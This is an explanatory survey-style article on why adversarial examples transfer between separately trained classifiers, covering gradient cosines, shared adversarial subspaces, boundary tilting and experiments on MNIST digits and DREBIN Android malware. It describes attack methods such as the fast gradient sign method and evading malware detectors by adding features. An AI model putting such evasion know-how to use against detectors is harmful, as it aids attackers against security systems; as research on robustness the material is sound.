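# Gradient alignment, shared adversarial subspaces and decision boundary similarity between models

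## How the gradients and decision boundaries of two models are compared

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would notice nothing unusual. For images, the alteration is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a pattern computed against one model also causes errors in a separately trained model. This matters because an attacker who cannot look inside a commercial system can train a substitute and use it to compute adversarial examples. Transfer is also surprising, since two networks that start from different random weights have no parameters in common.

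*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the first clear demonstration that images altered to fool one neural network can also fool another. The experiment used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The researchers split its 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B, which had layers of different widths, were trained on the first half. Network C had the same layer widths as A but was trained only on the second half. Each misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits. For every test digit, the researchers then searched for the smallest change that made A err, and tested B and C on the changed digits.

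| Change made to the test digits | Error of B (same data, other widths) | Error of C (other data, same widths) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06 per pixel) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change stretched to 0.1 per pixel | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 per pixel | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The sizes are root-mean-square changes on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. Size also mattered, since a change that only just fooled A rarely fooled C, while one about 60% larger fooled C on more than 40% of the digits.

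### Attacks, budgets and transfer rates

A classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input x, a list of d numbers (784 pixel values for an MNIST digit). Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower a loss J(x, y), which is large when the model gives little weight to the true label y. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of J with respect to the d numbers in x, with the parameters held fixed. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another.

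An attacker may change an input by at most ε, the perturbation budget, measured by a norm. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.1, the l∞ norm is 0.1 and the l2 norm is 2.8, because the image has 784 pixels and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

The simplest attacks take one step. Close to the input x the loss is roughly linear, so the best perturbation within a budget ε is the one with the largest inner product with the input gradient. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this perturbation for each norm. Under an l2 budget it is a step of length ε along the gradient. Under an l∞ budget each pixel can change by up to ε, so the best perturbation is ε times the sign of the gradient at each pixel. This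 is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* from their view that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

An iterative attack takes many steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves the input outside the perturbation budget, the attack projects it back to the nearest permitted point. The version Demontis and colleagues use allows up to 1,000 iterations and typically converges after about 100.

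Attacks also differ in aim. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack targeted when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and non-targeted (most papers write "untargeted") when any wrong answer will do. "Target" also has a second meaning, and in that sense both kinds of attack have a target model. The attacker computes the perturbation on a source model, or surrogate, and then tries it on the target model, which was trained separately.

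Some attacks look for the smallest change that makes the source model misclassify the input, as Szegedy and colleagues did for the table above. Others use the full perturbation budget to make the source model as confidently wrong as possible. Demontis and colleagues choose the second kind because, they argue, high-confidence examples transfer better. The increase from 5.9% to 43% is consistent with this.

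A raw error rate on the target model can overstate how well an attack transfers, because the target may also misclassify unaltered images. Szegedy and colleagues passed altered training images between models of different types. One was a linear classifier under such heavy regularisation (a penalty on large weights) that it misclassified 21.2% of unaltered training images. It misclassified 21.1% of the images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers, so the attack had not increased its overall error.

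In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) count an input only if the source and target models both classify the original correctly and the altered version fools the source. The transfer rate is the share of these inputs whose altered version also fools the target. For example, if both models classify 960 of 1,000 images correctly, the attack fools the source on 800 of those, and 400 of the 800 also fool the target, the transfer rate is 50%.

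Not all measures apply all three conditions. One by Hwang and colleagues, described in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), keeps every input that both models first classify correctly, whether or not the attack succeeded on the source. In the example, this raises the denominator to 960 and, if none of the 160 failed attempts fools the target, lowers the rate to about 42%. Percentages from different papers can be compared only after checking each paper's filter and budget.

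### Angle, overlap and gap

Gradient alignment compares the directions in which the two models are most easily pushed into error. With g for the source's input gradient and h for the target's at the same input, it is

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖₂ ‖h‖₂),

the inner product divided by the two lengths. It equals 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. For a one-step l2 attack on a roughly linear loss, it is also the fraction of the attainable loss increase that carries over to the target.

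The cosine between two models' gradients varies from input to input, and papers usually report its mean over a test set, as *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) does. A mean of 0.1 can come from a cosine of 0.1 on every image, or from a cosine of 1 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, and transfer would probably be quite different in the two cases. *TRS* (2021), which builds ensembles whose members do not share weaknesses, uses the smallest and largest cosine over all inputs and labels because it aims to bound transfer, and a mean guarantees nothing about any one input.

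Many directions besides the gradient may fool a model. To measure how many of them two models share, Tramèr and colleagues look for a set of orthogonal perturbations, each within the budget and able to fool the source model, and count how many also fool the target. If combinations of these perturbations still fool a model, their directions span an adversarial subspace for it.

The third comparison measures how far apart the two models' decision boundaries are along a chosen direction from an input. The inter-boundary distance is the difference between the distance at which the source model changes its label and the distance at which the target model does. It depends on the direction chosen, so it is not the shortest distance between the two boundaries.

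A two-dimensional example shows all three quantities. Each input is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a map, and both models are linear, so each boundary is a straight line. The source's boundary runs north–south, one unit east of the input, and the source's gradient points due east. The nearest point on the target's boundary is 1.2 units from the input, 30 degrees north of east, and the target's gradient points toward it. The angle between the gradients is 30 degrees, and its cosine is 0.87. A line drawn east from the input crosses the source's boundary after 1 unit and the target's after 1.39, so the inter-boundary distance in that direction is 0.39.

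With an l2 budget of 1.5, any step of that length within 48 degrees of due east fools the source. Steps between 7 degrees south of east and 67 degrees north of east fool the target. The two arcs overlap from 7 degrees south to 48 degrees north, a little over half of the source's arc. The north-east and south-east steps are orthogonal and both fool the source, but only the north-east one transfers to the target.

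Shifting or turning the target's boundary changes these quantities separately. In the table, the source model stays fixed and the attack is always a step of 1.5 units along its gradient.

| Target's boundary | Cosine | Boundary crossed, going east, after | Inter-boundary distance | Target fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 units away, 30° off east | 0.87 | 1.39 | 0.39 | yes |
| 1.4 units away, 30° off east | 0.87 | 1.62 | 0.62 | no |
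| 0.2 units away, 80° off east | 0.17 | 1.15 | 0.15 | yes |

The attack fails at a cosine of 0.87 but succeeds on the last target, at 0.17, because that target's boundary is so close to the input that a step mostly parallel to the boundary still crosses it. In real networks, the boundaries also curve, and the gradient at the input may not point towards the nearest part of the boundary.

### Reading a cosine against chance

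In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 between two directions can be strong evidence that they are related, though in two dimensions one would call them unrelated. If the axes are rotated so that one of two random directions in d dimensions lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other, written as a vector of length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine is therefore zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes precise the folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

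The chance level differs a good deal among the four datasets that recur in this literature.

| Dataset | Contents | Numbers per input | Typical chance cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits in ten classes | 784 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs in ten classes | 3,072 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet | photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.0026 |
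| DREBIN | Android applications, malicious or benign, described by yes/no features | 1,000 as Tramèr and colleagues use it, out of about 500,000 | 0.032 |

A cosine of 0.1 at a single input is thus under three times the chance level for an MNIST digit and nearly forty times for a cropped ImageNet photograph. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports gradient cosines for an ordinary momentum attack, which accumulates gradients from step to step. The mean was 0.185 among the surrogate models and 0.024 between the surrogates and the models held back for testing. Although small, the second figure would be about nine times the chance level for a 224 × 224 colour image.

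The 1/√d rule assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is not true of gradients. If two MNIST models both put nearly all of their gradient on the same 200 central pixels, chance alone gives a cosine of about 0.07, twice the figure in the table. A cosine well above chance shows only that the gradients are related. Whether they are related strongly enough to move an input across the target's boundary depends on the perturbation budget and on where the boundary lies.

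A sign attack discards the sizes of the gradient's entries, so some researchers compute the cosine between the signs of the two gradients instead. When no entry is zero, this cosine is the share of entries whose signs agree minus the share whose signs disagree, so a value of 0.1 means that 55% agree. It can differ widely from the cosine of the gradients themselves. The gradients (10, 1, 1, 1) and (10, −1, −1, −1) have a cosine of 0.94, since one large entry dominates, while their signs have a cosine of −0.5. Another variant, included in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, takes the absolute value of every entry first. For two vectors of independent, normally distributed entries, this raises the cosine expected by chance from zero to about 0.64.

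Even a carefully measured gradient cosine may agree with transfer rates in one set-up and contradict them in another. *FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 versions of flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections, with six ordinary convolutional networks. The input gradients of the flyvis models had a mean cosine of 0.14 with one another, against −0.08 for convolutional networks of equal size. When the perturbation size was set separately for each source model, the transfer rate was lower among the flyvis models, at 0.15 against 0.29. When all models had the same fixed budget, it was higher, at 0.61 against 0.50. The figures for the convolutional networks are based on only 24 yes-or-no outcomes, so the reversal may be partly noise, but it shows how much the choice of budget can affect a comparison of transfer rates.

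In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments, perturbations made for network A fooled network C 43% of the time, while perturbations made for C and scaled to the same size fooled A 27% of the time. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference by itself.

Researchers have proposed many accounts of which similarities between models explain transfer and what produces those similarities. The survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, lists similar features, similar weights, similar decision boundaries and overlapping adversarial subspaces, and notes evidence against similar weights on ImageNet. Some of these may be causes and others consequences. Two models might have close boundaries because they learned the same features from the same kind of data, or because their architectures push them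 towards the same simple functions. *FlyHack* attributes the higher cosines among its flyvis models to a shared architecture and training objective. Networks A and C also shared an architecture, but B, which had different layer widths, was vulnerable to perturbations made for C as well. At the stretched size, these perturbations fooled B half the time, although B and C had no training images in common.

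## Linear models and the first explanation of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely through the input space, as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. A random input would almost never land in a pocket, yet every test image would have one close by. This makes transfer hard to explain, because there would be no reason for two networks with different weights to have pockets in the same places. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed both vulnerability and transfer to near-linear behaviour. They argued that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one tends to fool the others.

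### How small changes add up

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score w · x + b, where w holds one weight for each input, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. The gradient of this score with respect to the input is w itself, so the perturbation that raises the score most under an l∞ budget of ε is ε sign(w). Every input then pushes the score upwards, and the total rise is

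ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The sum ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of the weights. If the n weights have average absolute value m, the rise is εmn. The l∞ size of the perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n. An 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should arguably ignore changes of that size, but a linear classifier with enough inputs cannot.

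An MNIST digit has 784 inputs. If every weight in a linear model has the same absolute size m, changing a pixel by ε moves the score up or down by εm. When the signs of the changes are random, most of the movements cancel, and the score typically shifts by about √784 = 28 times εm. When the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the score shifts by 784εm.

The matched perturbation also affects a second linear model whose weights have size m but agree in sign with the first model's on only 60% of the inputs. About 470 pixels raise the second model's score and 314 lower it, for a net shift of about 157 εm. That is a fifth of the effect on the first model but more than five times the typical effect of random noise. The advantage over noise grows with the number of inputs, as the same calculation for a 224 × 224 colour image shows.

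| Signs of the perturbation | Shift in the second model's score, 784 inputs | Shift, 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 28 εm, up or down | about 388 εm, up or down |
| Match 51% of its weights | 16 εm | 3,011 εm |
| Match 60% | 157 εm | 30,106 εm |
| Match 100% | 784 εm | 150,528 εm |

Modest agreement can therefore be enough for transfer, depending on the second model's score before the attack. The 60% perturbation changes the label if that score is 100 εm from zero, but at 200 εm the attack fails unless the attacker raises the budget by about a quarter.

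For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds exactly this worst perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 with this method, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A softmax classifier for all ten digits, which computes one linear score per digit and picks the highest, had an error rate of 99.9% under perturbations of the same size.

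Many components of deep networks are nearly linear. A ReLU unit passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Engineers favour these units because they are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation computed from one gradient, as if the network were linear, should therefore work on deep networks too. Their perturbation produced an error rate of 89.4% on an MNIST maxout network, which was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. This high success rate from a single step is good evidence that the gradient remains useful over that distance, but weaker evidence that linearity is the cause, since a curved function can also rise steadily in one direction.

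### From one network to another

On the linear view, a perturbation is adversarial if it has a positive inner product with the gradient and is long enough. Many directions satisfy the first condition, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along its fast-gradient direction and found that the wrong classification persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

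Broad regions make it more likely that two models' errors overlap, but they do not explain why the models often give the same wrong label. To explain this, the paper adds a second hypothesis, that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, because learning algorithms generalise. If its weights changed substantially from sample to sample, it would do badly on new images.

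An experiment with an ensemble fits this account. The researchers combined twelve maxout networks trained from different random seeds. Perturbations computed against the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations computed against only one member gave it 87.9%. Adversarial training, which visibly changed the weights, reduced transfer. Perturbations computed against the adversarially trained network gave the original network an error rate of 40.9%, compared with 89.4% for perturbations computed against the original itself.

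### Do different models make the same mistake?

To test the second hypothesis, the researchers computed adversarial digits on a deep maxout network and gave those it misclassified to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network is confident that a digit belongs to a class only when the image lies near a stored centre for that class. If deep networks resemble linear classifiers, the softmax model should repeat the maxout network's mistakes far more often than the RBF network does.

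| | Softmax classifier | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the maxout network's wrong label, among all the maxout errors | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Gives that label, among cases where it too is wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |
| Share of the maxout errors on which it too is wrong (first row ÷ second) | about 65% | about 29% |

The paper notes that the large gap in the first row comes partly from differences in how often the models err. Even after removing that effect, the softmax classifier repeats the maxout network's label much more often, as the linear hypothesis predicts.

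The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. If it chose evenly among the nine wrong digits, it would match the maxout network 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues also compared it with the softmax classifier, found 53.6% agreement, and concluded that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Another possibility is that some digits look alike. A distorted 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0, so any competent classifier, linear or not, might confuse 4 and 9. The paper gives no baseline for such confusions, so the test cannot separate the two explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer between models but does not account for every shared mistake.

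### Boundary tilting

The best-known criticism came from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accept that the shift εmn grows with the number of inputs n, but point out that the score w · x normally grows too. If the pixels and weights keep the same typical sizes, both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant.

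They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. At each size, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training images. Fooling the SVM on 99% of test digits took a perturbation of l2 length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Dividing these lengths by the square root of the number of pixels gives changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack. But enlarging an image by interpolation adds pixels without much information, so the result may not hold for photographs taken at higher resolution.

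A second example uses two classes of 100 × 100 images. In both, the left half is random noise; the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and gives equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker must change each of those 5,000 pixels by 0.5 to reach the decision boundary. This turns the right half grey, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes. The classifier has no adversarial examples even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity in high dimensions is not sufficient to produce them.

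Tanay and Griffin instead attribute adversarial examples to the angle of the decision boundary. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, and a boundary can separate the classes correctly there while being tilted so far that it passes very close to the images.

A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose one class is centred on (−1, 0), the other on (1, 0), and the second coordinate is zero for every real image. Model A uses the score x₁, and its boundary is 1 unit from each centre. Model B uses x₁ + 10x₂. It gives every real image the same score as A, but its boundary is only about 0.1 units from each centre, because a change in x₂ has ten times the effect on the score as the same change in x₁. Tilting the boundary in this way does not reduce B's accuracy. Real data vary at least a little in most directions, so a tilt can reduce accuracy, but the loss can still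 be slight. In one calculation by Tanay and Griffin, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance along the main one, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the data.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. On the 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4 degrees with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees with very weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weak regularisation the SVM overfitted, and the perturbations that fooled it were small and noise-like, similar to those that fool deep image classifiers. With more regularisation they were larger and resembled an average 3 minus an average 7. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggest that overfitting causes a non-linear form of tilting in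 deep networks.

This account fits the appearance of deep networks' perturbations better than the linear one, but it makes transfer harder to explain. In the two-dimensional example, a model C with the score x₁ − 10x₂ is just as accurate as A and B. Its weights have a cosine of −0.98 with B's, and a small step that makes B misclassify an input pushes C further towards the correct answer. If tilting came only from fitting chance patterns in a particular training set, networks trained on different images should tilt in different directions. For transfer to occur, something would have to make them tilt the same way, such as low-variance patterns in the data that help to predict the label.

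### Why should the weights be similar?

The linear explanation of transfer assumes that models that perform well have similar weights, but models A, B and C in the same example fit the data equally well with very different weights. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this similarity to generalisation, which requires models to agree on real images but places few limits on their weights in directions where real images hardly vary.

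Good performance does guarantee something weaker, which Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) prove in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*. Take a set of training points xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and let w* be the weights of the linear classifier with the widest possible margin. A standard result writes w* as a sum of terms αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and the products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. For any other linear classifier, with weights v and offset c, that labels every training point correctly,

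v · w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (v · xᵢ + c) > 0.

The offset c changes nothing because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero, and yᵢ(v · xᵢ + c) is positive because the classifier labels each point correctly. Moving a negative point far enough along w*, or a positive point far enough against it, therefore fools every such linear classifier. Charles and colleagues extend the result to classifiers trained on separate samples from the same distribution. With high probability, these classifiers share an adversarial direction for a substantial part of both training sets.

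The guarantee is about the direction of the perturbation, and the step needed may be large. In the two-dimensional example, w* points along the first coordinate, and a step slightly longer than 1 fools all three models. A step of just over 0.1 is enough to fool B alone. The accuracy of both models therefore does not ensure that small perturbations, like those that fool deep networks, will transfer between them.

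### What later work has kept

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear account's claim that a network is close to linear between an image and its adversarial version. ReLU networks consist of many linear pieces, and their algorithm finds every piece along a straight line. The line from an image to its fast-gradient perturbation crossed many pieces, more than a random line of the same length, and the gradient along it differed from the gradient at the image by over 250% on average. Adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces, so the more robust networks were more linear. These results contradict strict local linearity, but they do less to undermine the linear explanation of one-step attacks. A gradient that grows much longer without changing direction could also differ this much, and that growth would only help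 the attacker.

The claim about broad regions has held up better. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions, and in most cases it changed smoothly between them. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated points. They measured individual networks, so their results support the explanation of why adversarial examples are common but don't test whether two networks share them.

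Researchers still disagree about the role of dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, found that adversarial examples consistently became easier to construct as input dimension increased, contrary to the enlarged-MNIST result. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the linear theory as the first to attribute adversarial examples to excessive linearity in high-dimensional spaces. It agrees that high dimension is the cause, but argues that the problem lies in the sets of inputs a network assigns to one class, which have far too many dimensions.

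The assumption that models learn similar weights remains the weakest part of the account. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one-step attacks succeed even on networks with random weights. Two such networks have no training in common and no reason to share a gradient, so a network can be vulnerable to one-step attacks without its perturbations transferring. For linear models, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer depends directly on how similar the two models are. For deep networks, the relevant similarity is in the function from input to output, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function, and any input perturbation that fools one then fools the other.

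Some evidence suggests that ordinary deep networks may not be similar enough in this sense. On ImageNet, the gradients of separately trained networks are nearly perpendicular. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that similarity in adversarial sensitivity was close to zero between ordinary classifiers. It was consistently positive only between adversarially trained classifiers, where transfer was also stronger.

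## Small classifiers whose gradient angles predict transfer

Networks whose weights have nothing in common can still be compared by the angle between their input gradients. Demontis and colleagues derived how much of an attack should transfer at a given angle and tested the prediction on classifiers small enough to train many times. Other researchers then trained networks to have perpendicular gradients to see whether transfer would fall.

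### The share of an attack that carries over

With g and h again for the source's and target's input gradients, and J for the target's loss, a small perturbation δ changes that loss to approximately

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · h.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target, takes a step of length ε along h and raises the loss by ε‖h‖₂. An attacker who has only the source model steps along g instead, so δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and the loss rises by

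δ · h = ε (g · h) / ‖g‖₂ = ε cos(g, h) ‖h‖₂.

Dividing this by the white-box rise gives the cosine. At a cosine of 0.25, a transferred step achieves a quarter of the white-box rise, so the attacker needs four times the budget to match it.

Demontis and colleagues use the loss −y f(x), where f(x) is the model's score and y is the true label, +1 or −1. This loss is positive only when the model is wrong, so an attack succeeds if it pushes the loss above zero. Suppose the surrogate's loss gradient is g = (4, 3) and the target's is h = (0, 10). Their lengths are 5 and 10, so their cosine is 30/50 = 0.6. With a budget of 0.1, the transferred step is (0.08, 0.06), which raises the target's loss by 0.6. The white-box step is (0, 0.1), which raises it by 1. Both steps change the target's answer if its loss at x is −0.5, but only the white-box step does if the loss is −0.8.

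When the two models swap roles, the cosine is still 0.6, but the transferred step raises the loss by only 0.3 because the new target's gradient is half as long. Such a difference in gradient length may explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transferred better from network A to network C than from C to A. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, attribute such asymmetry to gradient length even between models with the same architecture, training settings and accuracy. They report that regularisation can make transfer symmetric.

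The cosine exactly equals the fraction that carries over only for an l2 budget. For a sign attack under an l∞ budget, that fraction is the share of ‖h‖₁ on inputs where the two gradients agree in sign, minus the share where they disagree. In the example this fraction is 1, because h is nonzero only on the second input, where the signs agree.

All of this assumes that the target's loss is close to linear over the step. That holds for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the model is linear or only slightly curved, as strongly regularised models tend to be.

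### Size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues define three measures and average each over many inputs.

Under the linear approximation, the size of the target's input gradient, S, determines the largest rise in loss that any attack can achieve within a given budget. How S is measured depends on the budget: it is the ordinary length of the gradient for an l2 budget, the sum of the absolute entries for an l∞ budget, and the largest absolute entry for an l1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input.

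Gradient alignment, R, is the cosine between the gradients of the source and the target.

The variability of the loss landscape, V, is the variance of the source's loss at a fixed input when the source is retrained on different samples of the same kind of data. If four retrained sources give losses of −1.0, −1.1, −0.9 and −1.0 at an input, V is 0.005. If they give −2.0, 0, −1.5 and −0.5, the mean is the same but V is 0.625. V does not appear in the first-order formula. The argument for using V concerns attacks that climb over many steps to a local peak of the source's loss. If that peak moves whenever the training sample changes, the target probably has no peak in the same place.

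S and V can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Multiplying a classifier's score by 10 changes none of its answers, but it makes S ten times as large and V a hundred times as large, and different algorithms put their scores on different scales. Demontis and colleagues add that both measures reflect a model's complexity (its capacity to fit the training data), which each algorithm controls through its own settings. In their experiments, weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest S of any model, yet white-box attacks with a budget of 1 gave it an error rate of 89%, compared with 100% for a weakly regularised ridge classifier (a linear model fitted by least squares). The cosine avoids the scaling problem because rescaling a gradient does not change its direction.

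### Eights against nines

For their main experiment, Demontis and colleagues used only the 8s and 9s in MNIST. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the target models on 5,900 digits and the source models on a different 5,900. They then ran an iterative attack on 1,000 test digits with l2 budgets of up to 5. A budget of 1 allows a root-mean-square change of 0.036 per pixel, and a budget of 5 allows 0.18.

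The sources were linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel (which permits a curved boundary), logistic regression, ridge classifiers and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each had a high-complexity version, with weak or no regularisation, and a low-complexity version, with stronger regularisation. The same ten models served as targets, along with two random forests, which combine the votes of 30 decision trees. The forests could not be sources because they have no gradient to follow.

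The linear SVMs are the easiest to interpret because a linear model's gradient is its weight vector, apart from the sign. The table gives results at a budget of 1.

| Source SVM | Target SVM | Cosine | Target's error, transferred attack | Target's error, white-box attack | Ratio of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weakly regularised | weakly regularised | 0.14 | 9% | 96% | 0.09 |
| strongly regularised | weakly regularised | 0.32 | 28% | 96% | 0.29 |
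| weakly regularised | strongly regularised | 0.35 | 5% | 19% | 0.26 |
| strongly regularised | strongly regularised | 0.88 | 14% | 19% | 0.74 |

The ratio in the last column is close to the cosine, as the formula predicts, although error rates measure the loss only indirectly. A higher cosine does not guarantee a higher error, since the best-aligned pair produced an error of 14%, half that of the second row. Its strongly regularised target is hard to fool even when the attacker has full access to it. These errors include the 2% or 3% of digits that the targets misclassify without any attack, so the 5% in the third row represents very little transfer.

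The first row is relevant to whether accurate models must have similar weights. Two weakly regularised SVMs that learned the same task from different digits had a cosine of only 0.14, about four times the chance level for 784 inputs. With strong regularisation the cosine was 0.88. This is consistent with the idea that an overfitted boundary tilts in directions specific to its own training sample. It also means that an attacker who copied the weakly regularised target's algorithm and settings would do worse than one who used a more strongly regularised source.

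Demontis and colleagues found the same relationship across all 100 pairings of the ten sources with the ten targets that have gradients. At a budget of 1, R correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of transferred to white-box error, and at 0.99 with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the source and on the target. The second figure is less informative because six of the ten models are linear, and the best l2 perturbation for a linear model is its gradient scaled to the budget. The 100 pairings also reuse the same ten kinds of model, so they are not 100 independent tests.

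Attacks from strongly regularised sources transferred better on average for every learning algorithm. The next table gives the mean error over all twelve targets at a budget of 2. Demontis and colleagues call this mean the transfer rate, but it includes digits that the targets already misclassified and digits on which the attack failed to fool the source.

| Source | Weakly regularised | Strongly regularised |
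|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 43% |
| RBF SVM | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

The weakly regularised sources also had higher V. Demontis and colleagues attribute their poor transfer to instability, meaning that an attack on such a source finds a nearby peak in the loss that other models do not share. In one example, a change of length 0.45 fooled the weakly regularised linear SVM, while the strongly regularised one required 1.7. But stronger regularisation also improved the average alignment, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of V and R.

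The attacker needs little data. When the sources saw only 1,180 digits, the strongly regularised linear SVM still caused a mean error of 64%.

Gradient alignment can't explain why the attacks transferred to random forests, because a forest's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined. At a budget of 1, perturbations from most sources gave the forests an error rate of about 50%, no better than guessing between two digits. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An l2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross some such threshold on every path through a tree.

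### Android malware

Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on DREBIN with 5,000 of its yes/no features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious application but could not remove any, because removing them might stop it from working. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate applications, then measured how many of 1,000 malicious applications evaded detection.

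The correlation between R and the ratio of transferred to white-box evasion was 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the digits. Part of the drop probably comes from the kind of attack, because when an attacker changes only a few features, the cosine between whole gradients is not the exact fraction of the attack's effect that transfers.

Individual pairs of models still differed widely. The gradients of a strongly regularised linear SVM and a strongly regularised RBF SVM had a cosine of 0.55. After 30 added features, 64% of the malware aimed at the first model evaded the second, compared with 75% in a white-box attack. A weakly regularised ridge classifier had a cosine of 0.04 with the same target, and only 3% of the malware aimed at it evaded the target. The target missed 8% with no attack, so the added features made the malware slightly easier to detect. The random forests resisted the attacks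 much better than they had on digits, since a few added features rarely affect every tree.

Alignment also correlated with transfer in poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model's training data instead of its inputs, but its correlation with the error ratio on MNIST was only 0.31.

### Training for parallel or perpendicular gradients

The models in these experiments also differ in regularisation, gradient size and stability, so a correlation between angle and transfer doesn't establish that the angle is the cause. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) tested the angle more directly. On MNIST, they trained eight pairs of LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, toward parallel gradients and eight pairs toward perpendicular ones. They used gradients of the networks' outputs, whereas Demontis and colleagues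 used gradients of the loss. They then computed perturbations on one network of each pair with an iterative sign attack and tested them on the other.

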